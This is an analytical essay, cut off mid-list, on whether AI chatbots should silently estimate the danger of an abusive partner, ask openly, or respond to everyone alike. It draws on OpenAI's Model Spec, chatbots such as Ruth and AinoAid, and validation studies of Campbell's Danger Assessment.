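# Should conversational AI silently judge how dangerous an abusive partner is?

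## Abuse disclosures to chatbots and what estimating danger involves

Intimate partner violence (IPV) is physical, sexual or psychological harm by a current or former partner. It includes coercive control, a pattern of monitoring, isolating and threatening someone to make them obey. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) report that nearly 30% of women experience IPV during their lives. Most abusive partners never kill anyone, but a few do. Some people who live with an abusive partner now describe their situation to a conversational AI assistant, either a general one such as ChatGPT or a chatbot for abuse support. Designers have to decide whether the assistant should estimate how dangerous the partner is, and whether that estimate should change its reply.

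Take an invented message:

> How do I calm my boyfriend down when he gets jealous? He went through my phone again last night. He hasn't choked me since the summer so it's not like that, but he gets his gun out to clean it when he's in a mood, and I want things to stay nice until I move out on the 14th. He doesn't know yet.

The writer wants help with jealousy. She does not use the word "abuse" or ask whether she is safe, but her message is still a disclosure because she describes abuse. It also contains details that specialists in partner homicide look for. The Danger Assessment, a questionnaire that the nursing researcher Jacquelyn Campbell devised to estimate the danger that a partner will kill, includes questions about choking, guns and leaving the partner.

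An assistant could recognise the abuse in this message, estimate the danger of death, and choose a reply. These three different tasks are easy to confuse.

Recognising abuse means judging what has already happened, and language models disagree a good deal even about that. Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, took 475 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice, where people often describe abusive behaviour without seeing it as abuse. They rewrote each post for every combination of genders and asked four models whether intimate partner violence was present. When a woman wrote about a man, GPT answered yes for 16% of the posts, Grok 3 for 20%, Llama 4 for 31% and Gemini 3 for 32%. When both partners were women, the gap was wider, with GPT answering yes for 15% and Llama 4 for 40%. The researchers did not count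 "unclear" as a yes, and they had no expert labels, so the study does not show which model was right.

Estimating danger means forecasting what a partner who is not in the conversation will do. A message can describe unmistakable abuse, such as years of insults or a confiscated bank card, and give little reason to expect a killing, while a single incident mentioned in passing can give a lot. A careful reader can check whether a message describes choking, but can check a forecast only by finding out later what the partner did.

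The choice of reply depends on more than the danger. The boyfriend in the example reads her phone, so a long reply about escaping a violent man could put her at risk if he finds it. She may have no way to make a call. She also asked a question, and she may stop using an assistant that ignores it. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (Marcantonio, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), a review of 40 papers, cites a similar warning from Butterby and Lombard (2025) that developers must account for the possibility that a perpetrator has access to the phone.

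According to the same review, Butterby and Lombard also argued that a chatbot needs to identify the level of risk quickly, since the woman may be in immediate danger. This is a call for danger triage, which means sorting people by the estimated risk that a partner will kill or seriously injure them, so that they get different responses. An assistant can do this openly or silently. In an open assessment, it explains why it wants to ask about danger, gets the person's agreement, asks the questions and shares the result. In a silent estimate, it infers the danger from what the person has written, without telling or asking them.

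A silent estimate doesn't have to be a number or be planned by a designer. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes a hidden chain of thought, text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Users see at most a summary of this text. A model could note the choking and the gun there, treat the case as grave, and then write a more urgent reply without showing the woman the judgment behind it.

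The alternative to triage is to give everyone who discloses abuse the same safety information and the same route to an advocate, a trained specialist who helps abused people with safety planning, shelter and legal matters. An assistant that does this has to recognise abuse but doesn't have to estimate danger. A case for triage therefore has to show both that the estimates are good and that they lead to better replies than this standard one. Butterby and Lombard's list of what a chatbot might offer ranges from the police and emergency services to a therapist. These suit such different situations that either the assistant has to choose between them, using an estimate of danger, or the woman does.

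### How to measure a danger estimate

Suppose that 1,000 people disclose abuse to an assistant, and the assistant flags some of them as being in grave danger. A year later researchers find out what happened to all of them. These counts are invented:

| | Partner killed or gravely injured them | Partner did not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 15 | 196 | 211 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 784 | 789 |
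| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how common the outcome is in the group over a stated period, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%, in one year. It would change for a different group, such as women who have called the police, or a different period.

Sensitivity is the share of people later harmed whom the test flagged, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The five it missed are false negatives. Specificity is the share of people not harmed whom the test did not flag, here 784 of 980, or 80%. The other 196 are false positives. "Not harmed" means only that the partner did not kill or gravely injure them within the year, and many of those 980 people may be living with abuse that an advocate would take very seriously.

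Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people to whom the outcome happened: 15 of 211, or about 7%. Sensitivity and PPV have the same numerator, these 15 people, but different denominators. Someone who hears "75% sensitivity" and concludes that a flagged woman has a 75% chance of grave harm overestimates her risk about tenfold. Accuracy is also misleading, because an assistant that flagged nobody would classify 980 of 1,000 people correctly, compared with 799 for the assistant in the table.

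For a test that gives scores instead of a yes or no, another measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmed person scores higher than a randomly chosen unharmed person, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The table's flags can be treated as a score with two values. Of the 19,600 possible pairs of one harmed and one unharmed person, the harmed person scores higher in 11,760 and the two tie in 6,860, so the AUC is 0.775.

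The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If an assistant gave accurate probabilities and then halved them all, every figure would be too low, but its AUC would stay the same. Calibration measures whether the probabilities match how often harm occurs, so about 10% of the people given a 10% risk should turn out to be harmed. This matters a great deal for a silent estimate, partly because the user has no figure to question. If an assistant brings up emergency help only above some level of risk, poor calibration will also make it do so at the wrong level, even if it ranks people well.

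### How people use assistants for abuse

There are few figures on abuse disclosures to general-purpose assistants. Prakash and colleagues write that survivors "may begin" to consult chatbots before they reach a specialist clinic, which is a guess rather than a count. They also point out that survivors meet AI-written answers without seeking out a chatbot, since Google Search and Bing already include them. In a 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues, which Marcantonio and colleagues cite, 13.1% of 1,058 adolescents and young adults had used generative AI for mental health advice, and about two thirds of those did so at least monthly. These figures don't show how many of them wrote about a violent partner.

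More evidence is available about dedicated services. Ruth is a chatbot from the Parasol Cooperative, a nonprofit of survivors, advocates and technologists, and it runs on Anthropic's Claude. The National Domestic Violence Hotline, which offers live help across the United States by phone, chat and text, tested Ruth on its website for five weeks and then adopted it. Visitors started nearly 8,000 chats, more than nine times what the Hotline had estimated. They sent over 80,000 messages, or about ten per chat, which is enough to give a good deal of detail about a partner. The Hotline reports that 78% of users found the replies helpful. The pilot is good evidence of demand, but it is weak evidence of safety because the Hotline's announcement omits how many people answered that question and what happened to users afterwards.

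The National Domestic Violence Hotline's website offers its chatbot, Ruth, for times when a person cannot reach a live advocate, and during the pilot Ruth often encouraged users to contact one when they safely could. But some people use Ruth because they do not want to talk to an advocate. One pilot user wrote of having been too afraid to talk to anybody. Aimee, another chatbot for abused people, built on OpenAI's GPT, seems to draw similar users. Wintemute, who speaks for Aimee, told Nonprofit Quarterly that one user preferred it to advocates, and that many people never approach a domestic violence service because they don't want to talk to someone. Wintemute has a product to promote, but the Hotline's own technology chief makes much the same point about people who are not ready to talk.

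This makes the choice between the three responses harder. If everyone went on to speak to an advocate, the assistant could leave the danger questions to the advocate. But for someone who only ever talks to the chatbot, its reply may be the only help they get.

Researchers have mostly built chatbots for jobs other than estimating danger. Of the 40 papers that Marcantonio and colleagues reviewed, 26 describe purpose-built systems, which usually document incidents, make it easier to report abuse to the authorities and connect people with services such as counselling.

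An assistant also cannot be sure who is typing. Prakash and colleagues collected questions about technology and abuse from research papers, Reddit and Quora. They flagged some as possibly coming from abusers, such as a request for spyware that works on a recent iPhone, including 54 of the 193 questions in their final set. They chose the set to cover many kinds of abuse, so this is not an estimate of how often abusers write to chatbots. But an abuser can claim to be the victim, and an assistant that takes the claim at face value would judge the wrong partner to be dangerous.

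### What OpenAI's rules ask for

OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times, most recently on 29 October 2026. The October 2025 version has worked examples close to the invented message. OpenAI wanted the assistant to try to prevent imminent real-world harm whenever it identified a dangerous situation, under a rule that neither developers nor users can override. The assistant was to admit its lack of expertise, suggest precautions and keep to generic advice, without judging the person or prescribing a solution. The examples under this rule include a gas leak, someone loitering outside the user's home at night, unsteady scaffolding and a chainsaw, but none mentions a partner. The approved answer to the person frightened by the loiterer starts with advice to call the emergency services.

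This rule depends on a yes-or-no judgement of whether the situation is dangerous, and it has no scale for rating how dangerous a partner is. The closest thing to a scale is an instruction to consider "the level of risk" when a user asks for advice on something that could cause harm or death, and its examples are about handling tools.

A separate rule covers relationship advice. When a user is no longer sure she likes a man and asks whether to break up with him, the approved reply is to say that only she can decide and ask when her feelings began to change. That reply is sensible for an ordinary relationship, but it does not address the danger to a woman who plans to leave an armed man who has choked her. The model must recognise that danger to choose the right rule, so the rules already rely on a judgement of danger, but they include no guidance on how to make it.

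OpenAI's guidance on suicide is closer in structure. The company wanted the assistant to respond to a credible risk to the user's life even when the user had not stated it. In the example, someone who has lost a job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy rope. The assistant should say it is concerned about the person's safety and point to a crisis line, rather than just name a hardware store. It infers danger from passing details, as a silent estimate would from the choking and the gun, but then tells the user it is concerned. OpenAI adds a general caution that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

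OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised these rules around core values. The release note, as it appears in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and mentions changes to some default behaviours. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice, so the 2025 approach probably survives in outline. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases. The jealous boyfriend is a hard case because respect for the woman's agency favours answering the question she asked, while harm minimization favours raising one she did not ask.

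OpenAI has gone further for users aged 13 to 17. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe principles from December 2025 under which the model should prioritize prevention and early intervention when a credible risk arises, and encourage the involvement of trusted adults.

The same notes describe a kind of silent sorting that OpenAI was already using. In October 2025 the company wrote that a router was sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to particular models, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The router screened for distress, which is a poor guide to this kind of danger. The woman in the example writes quite calmly and might never have triggered it.

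## Three answers: estimate silently, ask openly, or respond to everyone alike

Few people have argued in print about what an assistant should do when someone's partner may be dangerous. The cases below for estimating silently and for responding to everyone alike are reconstructed from what developers and services already do. The case for asking openly is easier to attribute, because Campbell and other researchers wrote their risk assessments as questions for women to answer. But they wrote them for nurses, advocates and police officers to use, so applying their reasoning to software is partly a reconstruction too.

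### The case for a silent estimate

AinoAid, a chatbot for people who experience domestic violence, already does something like this in Finland, Germany, Austria, Spain and La Réunion. Vogt, Giljohann and colleagues (2025), in *From needs assessment to usability testing*, explain how it works. A language model writes each reply from the user's message, the chat so far and an expert-written knowledge base. Other models classify the message for risk, and if they flag a need, the system adds a card with helplines and local services. The user gets the card without asking for it or answering any danger questions. Butterby and Lombard's call for chatbots to identify risk quickly points the same way, though a call for speed is not a defence of silence. A fuller argument would go like this:

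1. Some people whose partners may kill them will describe the partner to an assistant, but never to anyone who would ask about danger.
2. They often mention danger signs in passing while asking for something else, and many do not know what the signs mean.
3. Some of them will send one message and leave, or would stop writing if the assistant began to ask about murder.
4. Any reply already rests on some judgement of how serious the situation is, because the assistant has to choose what to mention first and how urgently to put it.
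5. A judgement that draws on research into partner homicide would be better than a careless one.
6. Therefore the assistant should estimate the danger from what the person has written, and let the estimate shape its reply.

The point about people leaving the conversation is what makes this an argument for silence, since otherwise the assistant could just ask.

Services do miss many of these women, but perhaps not in a way that supports the argument. Much of the evidence comes from an 11-city US study, led by Campbell, of women whose partners killed or nearly killed them. Figures from it appear in *Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Validation Study* (Roehl, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2005), *Health Care Providers' Missed Opportunities for Preventing Femicide* (Sharps, Koziol-McLain and colleagues, 2001) and Campbell's slides, *Intimate Partner Homicide*. *Domestic violence homicides*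 (Wadman and Muelleman, 1999) looked at emergency department visits in Kansas City, and *Can Justice System Interventions Prevent Intimate Partner Homicide?* (Koppa and Messing, 2021) used the records of one large urban police force.

| Source | Women | Period before the attack | Share who had contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roehl and colleagues | 239 killed | 1 year | Shelter 5%, emergency department 74% |
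| Sharps and colleagues | 311 killed | 1 year | Any health care 41% |
| Campbell | Killed or nearly killed | 1 year | Shelter 4%, police 29%, medical provider 47% |
| Wadman and Muelleman | 34 killed | 2 years | Emergency department 44% |
| Koppa and Messing | About 78 killed | 3 years | Police 91% |

The 74% is hard to believe, given that it comes from the same study as the two rows below it. It would mean that about 177 of the murdered women had been in an emergency department, but Sharps and colleagues report that only about 128 had used any health care. Campbell's slides give a much lower figure for emergency department use, 35% of the women who had seen a medical provider, or about one in six overall. The sources do agree that hardly any of the women had gone to a shelter.

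Police contact ranged from 29% to 91%. The longer period explains some of that gap, and one city's police force may not be typical. Still, officers there made an average of 6.2 visits to each woman they had contact with, so these women were known to the police. In Kansas City, staff recorded domestic violence for only two of the 15 women who had been to an emergency department, and intervened for neither. A more accurate premise is that professionals met many of these women without finding out how much danger they were in. An assistant might do better if such women write to one, but we can't learn that from these studies, because the partners killed these women before people used chatbots in this way.

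The idea that people mention danger in passing has better support. Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* that clients often disclose risk indirectly, in vague language that both clinicians and software find difficult. Wintemute, the co-founder of Aimee, gave an example to KPRC (2024), a Houston television station. A woman mentions that she bought sheets her partner hadn't approved and broke out in a sweat on the way home. Wintemute called this a clear sign of financial abuse that the woman might brush off.

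Many women also misjudge the danger. Campbell (2004), in *Helping Women Understand Their Risk in Situations of Intimate Partner Violence*, reported that only about half of 456 women whose partners killed or nearly killed them had accurately perceived their risk of death. The figure is rough because, for the women who were killed, it relies on what a relative or friend remembered.

Any reply rests on some judgement, and an unplanned one can be arbitrary. When Prama and colleagues swapped the genders in posts about a woman and an abusive man, the share in which GPT found intimate partner violence fell from 16% to 12%. The share in which Llama 4 found an intent to control the partner fell from 32% to 22%. Gender is relevant to forecasting danger, since partners kill more women than men, but not to whether the events in a post amount to abuse.

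A deliberate estimate might not be better, because a model that assesses past abuse differently when the pronouns change may do no better when a developer tells it to predict a killing. The developer could instead remove most of the judgement by having the assistant give a fixed reply whenever it recognises abuse.

### The case for asking openly

*Assessing Risk Factors for Intimate Partner Homicide*, by Campbell, Webster and colleagues, reproduces the Danger Assessment as it stood in 1988. A woman filling it in first reads that nobody can predict what will happen in her case, but that she should know about the danger of homicide and see how many of the risk factors apply to her. She marks on a calendar the dates in the past year when her partner beat her, and rates each incident from 1 (slapping or pushing without injury) to 5 (use of a weapon). Then she answers 15 yes-or-no questions and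 adds up the yeses. The form ends with a request that she talk to her nurse, advocate or counsellor about what the result means.

Some police officers do something similar. Under a draft of the San Francisco Police Department's *Lethality Assessment* (2025), officers explain that answering questions about danger can help a person recognise when a situation is becoming more dangerous, then read the questions aloud. They can also contact an advocate from the scene if the person wants one.

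For an assistant, the argument would be:

1. Researchers have tested danger instruments as sets of questions that a woman, or someone who knew her, answers.
2. People leave out facts that bear on the danger, often because they don't know that the facts matter.
3. A woman can correct a mistaken estimate only if she knows about it.
4. Whether her partner may kill her is a grave judgement about her own life, and nobody should make it behind her back and act on it when they could ask her.
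5. An assistant is able to explain the questions, ask them and share the result.
6. Therefore it should offer her an open assessment instead of estimating the danger silently.

The invented message about the jealous boyfriend supports a clear yes to two of the 15 questions, since he has choked her and has a gun, and it hints at the answers about jealousy and control. The woman doesn't say whether he has threatened to kill her, forced her to have sex or become more violent over the past year. She would score 2 if only the clear answers counted, but 15 if every other answer were yes. Campbell and colleagues put women who score 4 or more at great risk and those who score 8 or more at very grave risk, so her message is compatible with any grade.

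Treating a missing answer as a no understates the danger. Campbell's slides mention this problem in the 11-city study's own data, and free text has many more gaps than an interview. A language model doesn't have to count yeses, and it may notice things that no questionnaire covers. But if it estimates danger some other way, the research on the Danger Assessment no longer supports its estimate.

The 11-city researchers also interviewed 30 women who had survived an attempted killing, 14 of whom had no idea how dangerous the man was. According to the slides, about 30% of the full group were clearly at risk, a skilled assessment could have identified roughly another 55%, and the remaining 15% were attacked with almost no warning. The researchers knew how each case had ended, which tends to make warning signs look more obvious. Even so, many women seem to know the relevant facts without recognizing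 the danger they indicate.

The argument from consent has to be about what somebody does with a judgement, because people form opinions about each other without permission all the time. Roehl and colleagues mention a police officer who told a fatality review, an inquiry into a domestic killing, about his last visit to the woman. The scene had looked like any other minor call, but the hair on the back of his neck stood up when he interviewed her. He didn't need her consent to react that way. But if he had quietly graded her case and used the grade to decide which services to mention, she would have had a fair complaint, since she might have told him what he had got wrong. This would be worse if her partner already made her decisions for her. Vogt and colleagues similarly argue that survivors should choose the pace and direction of their own search for help.

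They add, however, that survivors should not have to fear unpleasant questions, and questions about choking, rape and murder are extremely unpleasant. Some people will also think that the questions are meant for somebody else. Nour Norris, whose niece's ex-partner killed the niece and her mother in 2018, makes this point in the BBC's *Domestic abuse screening tool doesn't work, minister says*. She objects that DASH, the 27-question checklist that many UK police forces and services use, puts the onus on victims who often don't know that they are in an abusive relationship. The woman who wants to calm her boyfriend down might well decline a danger assessment for that reason. If she accepts, the questions and her answers may stay on a phone that he searches.

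Campbell designed the form for a woman who has a nurse, advocate or counsellor to talk to afterwards. Someone using a chatbot at night may learn that she scored 9 and have nobody to discuss it with.

### The case for the same response for all

Services began to sort abused people by danger partly because they couldn't give everyone everything. Roehl and colleagues wrote in 2005 that demand for emergency shelter in the US exceeded supply, and that the courts had too many cases to jail everyone they convicted of a misdemeanour against a partner. In the UK, as the BBC explains, victims with a "high" grade on DASH go on to specialist, intensive support. An assistant's help is different:

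1. Triage is a way to share out help when there is not enough for everyone.
2. Safety information from an assistant is not scarce, because giving it to one person takes nothing from another.
3. Everyone who discloses abuse can therefore get the information that the assistant would give to a person in the gravest danger.
4. If they all get it, a high grade has nothing left to add, while a low grade can only reassure someone or withhold something.
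5. Some of the low grades will be wrong, and a partner may kill someone whom the assistant has reassured.
6. Therefore the assistant should give everyone who discloses abuse the same safety information and the same route to an advocate.

The National Domestic Violence Hotline's *Domestic Violence Support* page comes close to responding to everyone alike. It gives every visitor the same options to call, chat with or text an advocate, the same safety-planning tools and the same directory of local providers. But most websites treat their visitors alike, so the Hotline's reasons may have nothing to do with triage.

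Jess Phillips, the UK's safeguarding minister, told the BBC that the systems that follow a risk assessment matter far more than the score. An assistant usually has no such system behind it. It can change the wording of its reply and the services it mentions, which is a small benefit given the risk of misjudging how much danger someone is in.

Roehl and colleagues argued that professionals need to fit the response to the danger, which is a reason for triage even when help isn't scarce. Too strong a response can violate the accused man's rights, disrupt the lives of the woman and her children, and put her off seeking help again. Too mild a response may fail to convince a woman that she is in danger if she believes he won't hurt her again. She may have to leave her home and friends and take her children out of school, and she won't do that unless she thinks staying is unsafe.

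Some of this doesn't apply to an assistant, which can't arrest anyone, but the problem of persuasion does. A standard reply alarming enough to persuade a woman whose partner will kill her would needlessly frighten many others, and a calmer one might not persuade her. Campbell and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the cutoff on the Danger Assessment. A cutoff that is too low scares women unnecessarily, while one that is too high misses women in extreme danger.

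A reply for everybody that covers guns, choking, stalking, children, phones and leaving would be very long, and a woman with a jealous boyfriend may have two minutes to read it. Campbell advises in her slides that a woman who intends to leave must not do it face to face. The woman who is moving out on the 14th badly needs to know that, but it might be the ninth item in the reply. Because she has mentioned the date, an assistant can put the advice about leaving first without judging how much danger she is in.

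The scarcity argument is weakest for advocates. The National Domestic Violence Hotline reports that demand for its services has doubled in the last decade. If a popular assistant sent everyone with a controlling partner to the hotline, the people in most danger could wait behind many others, or the staff would have to do the triage. If the assistant graded the danger first, the queue might be shorter, but the assistant would also fail to refer some people who needed the hotline.

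### Mixed designs

A developer can combine these approaches. The simplest way is to have the assistant name a danger sign that the person has mentioned, without scoring it. The assistant might answer the question about jealousy, then add that specialists take choking very seriously, even if it happened months ago, and offer a way to reach an advocate. It would rely on the general finding that choking is more common among women whose partners kill them, without predicting what this particular man will do. The woman can see what prompted the warning and can reply that the assistant has misunderstood. However, this approach may miss danger that comes from a combination of signs, none of which looks alarming alone.

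Aimee goes a little further. Wintemute told KPRC that if a user felt like the "bad person" in the relationship and noticed that her partner treated her differently in public, Aimee would ask some questions. Vowels and colleagues tested a more formal version in simulated conversations. One model acted as a therapist while a second checked for signs of risk, and when the second model found any, a third ran a structured assessment. In earlier work, the therapist model alone had detected only a minority of the risks a human coder identified.

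In these designs, the system asks openly, but only after a model monitoring the conversation has silently judged that there is a reason to ask. Anyone the model misses never gets the questions. AinoAid partly avoids this because its website also has a self-assessment questionnaire and a safety-plan template that any visitor can open. An assistant could likewise offer the danger questions to everyone who discloses abuse, and give those who decline the same safety information.

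### Facts on which the answers differ

Nobody has compared the three approaches in a working service. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence* (Bailo, Carsana and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 sources on AI tools for early support, including triage. Sixteen covered only technical or design work, and the other 11 went no further than audits, user feedback or similar studies. None piloted a tool inside a service with a documented handover to staff. Trials of safety-planning apps such as myPlan are somewhat informative, but most of the other evidence is less direct.

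The objection to judging someone behind her back is a moral one, although it carries less weight if asking would drive many people away. The rest of the disagreement depends largely on these questions:

1. How well do danger questions identify women in mortal danger when somebody does ask them? If they do badly, open assessment loses much of its appeal, and a silent estimate based on the same signs has little to build on.
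2. How often do police and services give a low or medium grade to someone who later comes to grave harm? Frequent misses would favour the same response for all.
3. How likely is a killing after a high score? If it remains very unlikely, urgent warnings will mostly go to people whose partners would never have killed them, whether the assistant asked or guessed.
4. Can a language model judge danger from what a person chooses to write? A silent estimate depends on this completely, and so does any design that waits for a warning sign before it asks.
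5. Does a danger score help a woman mainly because an advocate discusses it with her and sets it beside her own judgement? If so, a score from a chatbot may do much less for her.
6. What do missed danger and false alarms cost? If an extra warning does no harm, everyone should get it. If it frightens people away or exposes them to the partner, there is more reason to grade.
7. Do people who get graded replies end up safer than people who get the standard one? Accurate estimates would not be enough to establish this.

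## How well the Danger Assessment and its short forms identify women in mortal danger

Researchers can use a case-control study to test whether a questionnaire predicts killings. They start with killings that have already happened, find out what each relationship was like beforehand, and compare it with the relationships of abused women who are still alive. *Lethality Assessment Approaches* (Campbell, 2005) gives rarity and ethics as reasons for using this method. Because killings are rare, researchers would have to follow an enormous number of abused women to see whose partners killed them, and they could not ethically watch the danger grow without intervening.

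### Murdered women compared with other abused women

Most of the evidence for the Danger Assessment comes from one such study, which also supplied many of the figures above on women's contact with services. *Research Results From a National Study of Intimate Partner Homicide* (Campbell, Koziol-McLain and colleagues, 2004) began with the records of 545 killings by a current or former partner in multiple US cities. In 373 cases, the researchers found someone who had known the relationship well, and 307 of these informants agreed to an interview. The researchers then dropped 87 killings because the woman was under 18 or over 50, or because the informant knew of no earlier abuse, leaving 220. For comparison, they called random telephone numbers in the same cities and interviewed 356 women whom a partner had assaulted, seriously threatened or stalked in the past two years.

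Campbell and colleagues compared the two groups using odds ratios. Among the murdered women, 56% had a partner who had choked them or tried to, which is odds of 56 to 44, or about 1.27. Among the comparison women, the figure was 11.5%, or odds of about 0.13. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of nearly 10 (the paper reports 9.9). Only two danger signs had higher ratios: threats to kill her, at 14.9, and using a weapon on her or threatening her with one, at 20.2. The ratio was 9.2 for violent and constant jealousy, 7.6 for forced sex and 6.1 for a gun in the house. The man's threats or attempts at suicide differed little between the groups, although about a third of the killers also killed themselves.

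These signs tend to occur together, so their ratios can't simply be multiplied. In *Risk Factors for Femicide in Abusive Relationships*, a 2003 article on the same killings, Campbell, Webster and colleagues estimated how much each sign adds once the others are known. The ratio fell to about 3.4 for threats with a weapon and about 3.2 for threats to kill, but stayed at about 5.4 for the man's access to a gun. Choking no longer made a significant difference. Men who choke their partners often threaten them too, and the threats were better predictors of a killing.

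Someone who knows only that a man has choked his partner still has good reason to worry, partly because he is more likely to have threatened her as well. But someone who already knows about the threats and the gun learns less about her danger from the choking than they would expect from the 9.9. Women who had left a highly controlling man after living with him had higher odds of being killed than women to whom neither the control nor the separation applied. The odds were between about 3.4 and 9 times as high, depending on what else the researchers adjusted for. The woman in the invented message, who plans to move out on the 14th, may soon be in that position.

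On the original 15 questions, the murdered women averaged 7.4 yeses and the comparison women 3.2. The 2004 chapter gives these results for different cutoffs:

| Score treated as high | Sensitivity: murdered women who scored high | Specificity: comparison women who did not |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4 or more | 83.4% | 60.8% |
| 5 or more | 77.9% | 70.2% |
| 6 or more | 69.1% | 79.6% |
| 7 or more | 58.0% | 87.1% |
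| 8 or more | 50.8% | 91.5% |
| 9 or more | 39.8% | 93.7% |
| 10 or more | 28.7% | 95.3% |

A cutoff of 4 misses about one in six of the murdered women and flags almost 40% of the comparison women. Raising the cutoff to 9 reduces the share of comparison women flagged to about 6%, but misses 60% of the murdered women. Campbell and colleagues advised advocates to begin assertive safety planning at a score of 4, and courts to use a threshold of 7 or 8 in bail and sentencing decisions. They called every cutoff "suggestive, not definitive". Joining the points in the table gives an AUC of about 0.80, which is good for a short questionnaire that Campbell wrote years before the study.

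### How far to trust the comparison

Friends and relatives answered for the murdered women and often didn't know the answers. In 71 of the 220 cases, the informant could not say whether the man had choked the woman, so the 56% refers to the other 149 women. The odds ratio would be about 5 if none of those 71 women had been choked, and about 18 if all of them had. In their adjusted analysis, Campbell and colleagues counted "don't know" as "no", which probably made the more private warning signs look weaker than they are.

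An informant who knows how the relationship ended might also remember more threats than the woman herself would have reported. To check this, the team ran a small pilot with women who had survived an attempted killing. The women's scores agreed well with those based on their informants' answers, and the informants showed no clear tendency to exaggerate. However, an informant whose friend survived may remember events somewhat differently from one whose friend died.

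The comparison group may also include too few women in the most dangerous relationships, since they may have been the least willing to talk to a stranger on the telephone. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that this would inflate the odds ratios. The size of the problem is hard to judge because the 2003 article reports that 77% of eligible women agreed to take part, while the 2004 chapter reports 43%.

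The researchers also excluded 59 killings solely because the informant knew of no earlier abuse. This makes sense for a questionnaire about abusive relationships, but it means the 83% sensitivity applies only to killings that followed abuse the informant knew about. An assistant may hear from women who have never told anyone they are being abused.

### The weighted version of 2009

Campbell and two colleagues later used the study to revise the questionnaire, and published the new version in 2009. It has 20 questions, with additions on stalking, the man's unemployment, the woman leaving him after living together, and children who are not his. Some answers also count for more, and Carepatron's *Danger Assessment*, a template from a software vendor, lists the weights. Each yes scores one point. Owning a gun adds four more, as does the woman having left him after living together in the past year.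 His unemployment adds three more. Threats to kill, the use or threat of a weapon, and his avoiding arrest for domestic violence each add two more, while forced sex and a child who isn't his each add one more. Choking adds nothing beyond its first point, and three points are subtracted if the couple never lived together.

The total places a woman in one of four levels: variable danger (below 8), increased danger (8 to 13), severe danger (14 to 17) or extreme danger (18 and above). In the invented message, the gun adds five points and the choking adds one, so the woman's clear answers total 6, which is in the lowest level. Each question she hasn't addressed could raise her score. Moving out on the 14th will add five points and bring it to 11, even if her boyfriend does nothing new.

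In *Risk Assessment Instruments for Intimate Partner Femicide*, a review of 33 studies, Garcia-Vergara, Almeda and colleagues (2022) report high accuracy for this version, with an AUC of 0.916, 79% sensitivity and 86% specificity. It was tested on 194 women whose partners had tried to kill them. The weights came from a separate group of 310 killings, which makes this a better test than scoring the same cases used to set the weights.

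But the revision was apparently fitted and tested against the same comparison women, since Garcia-Vergara and colleagues list only one such group, of 324 abused women. These women were also relatively easy to tell apart from women who had nearly died. In the 2003 analysis, the researchers had removed 13 comparison women who said that their worst injuries could have killed them, and Campbell describes the rest as women whose abuse was never that severe. Removing the 13 made sense, because it would be odd to count a woman who almost died as unharmed, but it left a wide gap between the groups.

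Women who have already been in touch with the police, health care or victim services are more like the ones an advocate meets. When the analysis covered only these women, the AUC fell to 0.86 and specificity to 76%.

### Following women forward in time

In a prospective study, researchers give women the questionnaire and later find out what happened to them. Too few of the women are killed to use killings as the outcome, so researchers usually count severe assaults. The largest early comparison was RAVE, the validation study by Roehl and colleagues. They interviewed 1,307 women in New York and Los Angeles, most of whom were seeking protection orders, had called the police or were living in shelters. They reached 782 of them again after six to twelve months. Nearly one in three had been assaulted again, and 8.8% said the man had tried to kill them.

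Each woman answered two of four sets of questions, which the researchers assigned at random. One was the revised Danger Assessment. DV-MOSAIC is a computer-assisted method for investigating threats, which the researchers turned into a 46-item questionnaire. The Domestic Violence Screening Instrument (DVSI) has 12 questions, mainly about the man's criminal record and employment, and the Kingston Screening Instrument (K-SID) has ten questions plus a measure of his poverty. These were the AUCs for severe assault:

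| Method | AUC | AUC after allowing for protective action |
|---|---:|---:|
| Danger Assessment | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| DV-MOSAIC | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| DVSI | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| K-SID | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The Danger Assessment ranked first of the four instruments, but the comparison favoured it. Campbell designed it for interviews with abused women, whereas the other three were meant to draw on criminal records or interviews with the man as well. She was also the study's principal investigator. She has written that she is "hardly unbiased" about such instruments, and has called for more studies by people who didn't develop them.

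An AUC of 0.67 means the tool ranks about two in three pairs of women correctly, but women in its highest level were about 11 times as likely to be severely assaulted later as women in its lowest. Severe assaults followed for 2 of the 67 women in the lowest level, 16 of 98 in the next, 19 of 79 in the third and 47 of 144 in the highest. The two lower levels still included 18 of the 84 women who were severely assaulted.

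Treating the two upper levels in these counts as high risk gives a sensitivity of 79%, the same as in the 2009 test on attempted killings. Specificity is only 48%, compared with 86% in that test. The questionnaire identified the same share of the women in danger, but it flagged about half of the others, rather than one in seven.

A more recent study used attempted killing as its outcome, which is much closer to killing. Garcia-Vergara and colleagues report that researchers tested an updated Danger Assessment on 1,008 women and obtained AUCs of 0.70 and 0.71. Sensitivity was between 69% and 75%, and specificity between 56% and 62%.

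### The short forms

An emergency nurse or a police officer rarely has time for 20 questions and a calendar. The DA-5 cuts the assessment to five, which MDCalc's *Danger Assessment Tool for Domestic Abuse*, an online calculator for clinicians, lists as follows:

- whether the violence has become more frequent or severe in the past six months
- whether the partner has ever used a weapon or threatened her with one
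- whether she believes the partner is capable of killing her
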